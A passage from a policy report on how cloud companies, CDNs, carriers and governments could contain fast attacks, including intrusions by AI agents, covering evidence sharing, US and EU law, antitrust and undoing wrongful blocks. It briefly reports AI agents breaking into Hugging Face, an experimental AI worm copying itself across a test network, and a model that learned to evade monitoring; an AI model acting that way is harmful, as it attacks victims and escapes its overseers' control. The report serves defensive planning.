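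| The PHP flaws | WAF rules | Cloudflare | About 4 days | Customers' contracts | Customers shielded before the fixes | False positives likely, number unknown | Rewritten requests, direct connections |
| The Aisuru botnet | Scrubbing, null routes, seizures | Cloudflare, Lumen, three governments | Seconds for floods; about a year for C2 servers | Control of own networks; government seizures | Floods absorbed; C2 back within hours | TCPShield lost its host | New C2 servers and devices |
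| Conficker and later domain seizures | Domain names | Registries, ICANN, Microsoft, courts | About 12 weeks for Conficker | Voluntary agreement; later, court orders | Early versions cut off, machines still infected | A few sites shut; by No-IP's count, 1.8 million customers hit | Longer lists, peer-to-peer control |
| Removing rogue software from devices | Malware removal, domain seizures | Google, FBI | About 11 months for PlugX | Users' terms, court orders, warrants | PlugX deleted; IPIDEA rebuilt in five months | None reported | Uncertified devices, built-in tools |
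| Self-replicating AI in experiments | None | Researchers only | Not tested | None needed | One worm copied itself to 62% of a test network | None | Another machine running the model |
| Ordering a shutdown | Hosted model | US Commerce Department, Anthropic | Hours from order to shutdown | Export law | Two models offline, for most users for 18 days | All users, including defenders | Another provider, downloaded weights |

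The fastest responses came from companies acting alone on their own networks, for customers who had already agreed to their terms. Cloudflare, for example, could discard a flood of traffic without asking anyone. When another party held the evidence or the authority to act, the response usually took days, weeks or months. The comparison is rough, because a flood of 30 terabits per second is much easier to notice than a leaked login. But to contain an intrusion that moves as fast as the one at Hugging Face, several firms would have to do in hours what has often taken them weeks.

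### Noticing the attack

Automated systems already detect traffic floods and known exploits and respond without waiting for a person. In the cases involving AI agents, a tool often recorded an early sign, such as OpenAI's alert of June 27 or the two attacks that Cloudflare blocked at an Australian health agency, but this did not lead anyone to stop the agents. When a tool blocks a request, someone should also check what else the visitor tried and on which servers.

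Small organizations depend on public warnings for much of this, and those warnings have become scarcer in the United States. Michael Daniel heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence. He says in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that the cybersecurity agency CISA now sends fewer alerts and that the US standards agency adds explanations to only some newly listed security flaws. He blames staff and budget cuts.

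According to the Atlantic Council (2026), cloud companies do not fully disclose flaws in their services that require no action from customers, and no system checks whether a flaw in one company's cloud also exists in another's. The US government had a board that investigated major incidents, including a 2023 break-in at Microsoft, but dissolved it in early 2025.

### Recognizing one attack in several firms' records

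In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered they were investigating the same attacker because a stolen credential came up in conversation. Relying on such conversations becomes harder as more firms are involved. Twenty firms that compare evidence in pairs need 190 relationships, while a shared matching service needs only 20 connections.

Such a service could work without collecting the firms' secrets. Each firm would submit scrambled versions of the credentials, file names and addresses it found in a serious incident. The same input always gives the same scrambled result, so the service could tell two firms when they hold the same item. Their staff could then talk to each other.

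Simple scrambling protects a long random credential, which nobody can guess, but not an ordinary internet address. There are only about 4.3 billion such addresses, and a single graphics processor can scramble them all within seconds to find the match. For addresses, firms would need a method such as private set intersection, a cryptographic procedure that reveals only the items two parties have in common.

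Addresses also produce false matches. If two firms each flag 1,000 addresses a day, chosen at random from the same million cloud addresses, they will share about one a day by coincidence. With 20 firms, there will be about 190 such matches a day. A match on a long random credential could therefore alert staff immediately, but a match on an address should require supporting evidence.

Several existing channels do part of this work:

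- **Industry sharing centres**, known as ISACs, pass warnings among companies in one sector, such as banking or information technology. An attack that moves from an AI developer to a cloud company to a paste service crosses sectors.
- **Automated Indicator Sharing** is a US government system that sends technical warnings from machine to machine. CRS's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), a briefing by Congress's research service, explains that participants sign an agreement and connect their own server. Most of the warnings come from government agencies, so it does little to match one private firm's evidence with another's.
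- **The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative**, which CISA started in 2021, brings companies and agencies together to plan and respond. Its first partners included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. Participation is voluntary, and the programme cannot order a member to cut anyone off.
- **The Frontier Model Forum** is an association of AI developers. Its members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the three largest cloud companies, but not SpaceXAI or any start-up.

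The Atlantic Council wants the government to set up a new centre for threats to AI systems, an idea already in the Trump administration's AI plan. The centre would be more useful for containing attacks if its members included cloud companies, CDNs and carriers as well as AI developers.

### What American law protects, until December 11

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the Sharing Act) gives American firms most of their legal protection for comparing evidence. The U.S. Code section *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* lets a company share "cyber threat indicators" with any other company or with the government, even where another law would forbid it. An indicator is information that helps identify a threat, such as the address of a command-and-control (C2) server or the technique behind a break-in. Without this permission,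 privacy law might stop a host from passing on what it found in a customer's account. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

The Act gives companies more protection for sharing information than for blocking. U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* bars lawsuits over monitoring and sharing that follow the Act's rules, but does not list blocking. CRS says the protection also covers "protective actions", but the text of the law does not support that. The Act allows a company to run defences on its own systems to protect its own rights or property, and on another organization's systems with written consent. A host that disconnects a customer to protect a third party may have to rely on its contract with that customer rather than on the Act.

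The Act also does not require anyone to share a warning or act on one. If Hugging Face had known about the container on Modal and warned the company, Modal could have ignored the warning without violating the Act, though other laws or its contracts might have required a response.

As of December 5, 2026, the Sharing Act is in force, but its latest extension runs only to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The Act first expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since let it lapse and revived it for short periods. In November, 35 business groups asked for a ten-year renewal, arguing that AI has shortened the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The House's version of the annual defence bill includes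 a ten-year renewal, but the Senate's does not.

Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee in charge, will support a long renewal of the Sharing Act only with an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The Act covers technical threat data. A senior Democrat has accused Paul of confusing it with the agency CISA, which has the same initials and whose past work on disinformation he objects to.

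The law's expiry might do less immediate damage than the business groups suggest. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term law, although the uncertainty may have discouraged organizations from starting to share. But existing members of a sharing group already trust each other, whereas the agents in July used services whose owners had probably never dealt with Hugging Face's security staff. A lawyer at one of those services might well want to wait before sharing information if the law had lapsed the week before.

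### Deciding to cut off a customer

Most providers already have the right to suspend an attacking customer, because their terms of service forbid attacks and usually allow immediate suspension. The Sharing Act leaves those contracts unchanged. It is harder to settle how sure a provider must be before it suspends a customer, and the provider has a financial incentive to wait.

Suppose a wrongful suspension costs a host $50,000 in refunds and lost business, while ignoring a real attack costs the host $1,000 and the victim $1 million. If *p* is the probability that the warning is correct, *L* the loss from ignoring a real attack and *S* the cost of a wrongful suspension, suspending the customer makes sense when

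*p × L > (1 − p) × S*

In an example with invented figures, a host that counts only its own losses will wait until it is 98% sure of an attack before acting, while one that also counts the victim's loss should act at about 5%. Including the harm to an innocent customer would raise both thresholds, but a host that bears the losses from its mistakes and not from its delays will still have an incentive to wait.

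In 2009, an American appeals court protected the antivirus maker Kaspersky from a lawsuit by Zango, whose software Kaspersky had blocked. The court relied on Section 230, a law that protects internet firms from liability when they restrict material they find objectionable. Ten years later, the same court refused to extend that protection to a security company accused of blocking a rival's product to gain an advantage.

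Faulty updates expose providers to a different risk, lawsuits from customers. After the CrowdStrike failure, Delta Air Lines estimated its losses at about $500 million and sued the company. CrowdStrike argued that its contract with Delta limited damages to a small fraction of that, but in May 2025 a Georgia judge let most of Delta's claims proceed.

A provider can reduce both kinds of error by starting with a step it can reverse. It could slow a suspicious machine or cut its outgoing traffic for 30 minutes while a person checks, and suspend the account only if the evidence holds up. Such a pause resembles Gruetzemacher's circuit breakers, which he compares with the automatic halts on stock exchanges. Half an hour offline would be a nuisance for most websites but could be dangerous for a hospital's server, so providers need to ask customers in advance which machines never to pause automatically.

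### Duties in the European Union

Two European laws require more of providers than the Sharing Act does. One is NIS2, a cybersecurity directive that member states had to adopt by October 2024, though many missed the deadline. It covers cloud companies, data centres, CDNs, carriers and domain-name services, among others. They must manage security risks and, after learning of a significant incident, send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and, in most cases, a final report within a month of that notice.

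The early warning under NIS2 is much quicker than the 15 days in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, though slower than the agents at Hugging Face acted. It goes to a national authority or response team, which may not know which other hosts carry part of the attack. The provider must also tell its affected customers where appropriate. NIS2 encourages companies to exchange warnings voluntarily, but it does not require a host to warn another company's customer.

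The Digital Services Act is mainly about illegal content, but its rules for hosting companies also matter here. A host is generally not liable for what customers store or do on its service until it learns of something illegal. It must then act promptly or risk losing that protection, which gives it a reason not to ignore credible warnings. Hosts do not have to monitor everything, and they do not lose their protection just because they look for illegal activity in good faith.

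A host that suspends a customer for illegal content or for breaking its terms must also explain why, say whether it relied on automated tools, and describe how to challenge the decision. It can send the explanation when it suspends the customer, so the duty need not delay containment. But a host acting on another firm's warning needs enough evidence to explain the suspension.

### The dispute over private blocking power

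Civil-liberties groups worry that infrastructure firms will get used to cutting people off. In 2022 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, and dozens of other organizations called on these firms not to police content. A social network can remove one post, while a carrier or content-delivery network can usually act only against the whole site. The people it cuts off may have no contract with it, no hearing and no other provider. A government that cannot lawfully ban a publication might quietly ask a company to cut it off.

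Cloudflare has voiced similar doubts about its own power. It dropped a neo-Nazi site in 2017 and the message board 8chan in 2019, and later said that authoritarian governments had responded by asking it to stop protecting human rights organizations too. In September 2022, it blocked Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users harassed people, citing an immediate threat to human life. It called the decision "a dangerous one that we are not comfortable with". Withdrawing a CDN's protection also exposes a website to denial-of-service attacks, which attackers can use to silence it.

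Defenders of quick action reply that attack traffic is not speech. A filter for PHP2Shell blocks a request because it would make a server run a stranger's commands, regardless of the sender's opinions. Someone whose requests are blocked can still publish anything they like. This is a good argument for WAF rules, flood filters and revoking stolen credentials, because these measures leave lawful content in place.

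Removal works less well for published tools. In March 2021, GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed a researcher's code for attacking Microsoft's email servers while criminals were exploiting the same flaws. Some security researchers protested that defenders learn from such code and that Microsoft had an interest in hiding it. Cairn, the program behind the break-ins of October 2026, raises the same difficulty because it has legitimate uses. Cutting off a user who has attacked a website is easier to justify than removing the tool for everyone.

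One test is whether the provider would take the same step if it knew nothing about the customer's views. Another is whether the block ends when the attack ends. A provider that publishes the number of its emergency blocks, the reasons for them and the errors would give outsiders some way to check. Without that information, critics have to trust the firm. The argument over Paul's amendment shows how distrust about speech can hold up a law on technical threat data.

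### Acting together under antitrust law

Closing one route often prompts an attacker to move to another, so firms may need to act within the same hour. Suppose an agent works through six hosts, and each host has a 90% chance of cutting it off within an hour of a warning. If the chances are independent, all six will succeed only 53% of the time. With ten hosts, the figure falls to 35%. An agent with one route left can start rebuilding the others. Closing every route at once, as police forces and companies did against GameOver Zeus, prevents this.

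Competitors who plan joint action worry about antitrust law. Under the Sharing Act, firms do not break that law by exchanging threat indicators or by helping each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat. But the Act does not permit boycotts. If Amazon tells Microsoft and Google that an account is attacking websites, and each company makes its own decision, the Act probably protects them. An agreement among the three never to serve a certain company again would be much riskier.

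AI developers want protection for a different kind of cooperation, in which they agree to slow the development or release of their models. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally coordinated a slowdown (AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). Anthropic's chief executive had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive had said that safety work need not wait for one. That month, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to create an exemption through Congress.

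The request has met resistance. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that a state government could authorize the cooperation without an act of Congress and without violating federal law. The state would have to supervise what the companies did, which may be difficult for an industry-wide agreement.

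The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, reports experts' answers on whether agreements to slow new AI capabilities need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the antitrust agencies. One warned that past industry collaborations had set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another doubted that regulators should weigh safety against competition at all, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected professional engineers' argument that a ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

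Guidance has two weaknesses in an emergency. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that it would not bind private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers who sued in September. A company can also ask the agencies about a specific plan, but the answer often takes months. The authors, who had worked on an earlier proposal for such a law, support a bipartisan bill introduced in July and modelled on the Sharing Act. The bill would protect cooperation on listed AI risks, including a serious loss of the ability to oversee or disable an AI system. Companies would have to prove good faith and notify the Justice Department before agreeing on a delay.

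Containing an attack in progress does not depend on settling this dispute. The Sharing Act already covers evidence about break-ins, including those by AI agents. It is less clear whether the Act covers a developer's warning that its model has learned to evade monitoring but has not yet attacked anyone. Daniel thinks the Act's definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but that updating them would help. Renewing the Act for a long period with clearer definitions would do more for containment than an exemption for slowing research.

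### Early access and the Paris Call

Some cooperation takes place before any attack. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The programme, Project Glasswing, included Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, which run several of the control points in the table. The Linux Foundation also took part, which matters because no single company can repair every Linux machine.

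Glasswing helps these firms prevent attacks, but early access to a model does not show a cloud company which of its customers is attacking somebody. Firms outside the programme also had to wait while similar abilities spread to other models. Still, its members have an established contact at the AI developer, which the hosts in the Hugging Face intrusion lacked. Anthropic and other developers could use such contacts to send urgent warnings about their own agents.

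The Paris Call, which governments and AI companies first signed on November 9, 2026, commits its signers to information sharing and early warning, and calls rapid alerts essential (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Developers also promise to maintain ways of shutting down the models they control. But for serious cyber and AI control incidents, the signers recognize only the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They set no deadline and name nobody to receive an alert at night. The French safety group CeSIA says the declaration lacks teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

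Another gap is that Microsoft is the only large cloud and operating-system company on the list of signers. Amazon, Google, Apple and Cloudflare are absent, as are all the big carriers. Hugging Face and OpenAI, the victim and the developer in the July intrusion, are on the list, but Modal is not. The Dutch government names nine states and nine companies, but Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), which relies on a Canadian announcement, gives six states and ten companies and says that others can still join.

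### Firms and states outside the agreement

Neither the United States nor China has signed the Paris Call, although most of the largest providers are based there. Some hosting companies also attract criminal customers by ignoring complaints. A voluntary agreement cannot bind any of them. The faster an AI worm spreads, the larger the share of machines that cooperating providers must cover to contain it.

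Providers can sometimes isolate a host that refuses to act. In November 2008, two carriers disconnected McColo, a California hosting company whose customers controlled large spam botnets. Spam worldwide fell by more than half almost immediately, but recovered within months as the spammers found new hosts. Disconnecting a host also cuts off its honest customers, so carriers should first warn the host and give those customers time to move, unless the attack is doing serious damage every hour.

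Governments can add pressure through sanctions. In 2025 the United States sanctioned Aeza Group, a Russian hosting company it accused of serving criminals. Sanctions make it harder for a host to buy equipment and connections from foreign suppliers, but they don't shut down servers in a country that protects the host.

States may also cooperate on a narrow technical problem without joining a wider agreement, as China did against Conficker. Washington and Beijing might agree to exchange the addresses of infected machines even if they would not accept a shared power to shut down models. Each government would still worry about revealing to the other which attacks it could detect, so both would probably share very little about their most sensitive networks.

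### Undoing mistakes

Sharing evidence also spreads errors. If one company wrongly reports an address and 19 others copy the report, the customer using that address may have to appeal to 20 firms, most of which have never heard of that customer. Even if the first company quickly corrects its own records, the other 19 may still have the error.

Every shared warning needs an identifier, the name of the firm that issued it and an expiry date. If the issuer withdraws the warning, members' systems can find the blocks that depend on it and lift them automatically. If the issuer forgets to withdraw it, the blocks still end on the expiry date. For a botnet whose addresses change as quickly as Aisuru's did at first, blocks could expire after two days unless someone reported new attacks.

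Letting a block expire is risky when the threat is only hiding, which is why Gruetzemacher wants containment of a hostile AI to last until the threat is gone. A block on a machine known to be infected should stay until the owner or host has cleaned the machine. A block on an address that merely sent suspicious requests should lapse by default, because the next person to use the address is probably innocent.

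Some measures are much easier to reverse than others. A carrier can remove a null route within minutes, while a cloud company that deletes a customer's machine may destroy the only copy of its data. Suspending the machine and keeping its disk stops the attack just as well and preserves evidence, which would help other hosts recognize the same agents.

The main thing providers lack is a quick way for outsiders to complain. A locked-out customer can usually open a support case, but a visitor blocked by a CDN, or a household behind a null route, may not know which company to contact. An emergency desk that answered within an hour and could lift a block across all participating firms would help both. The firms could also pay into a fund that compensates customers for wrongful emergency blocks. If the fund covered most of the $50,000 in the earlier example, a host would have less reason to wait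 until it was 98% sure.
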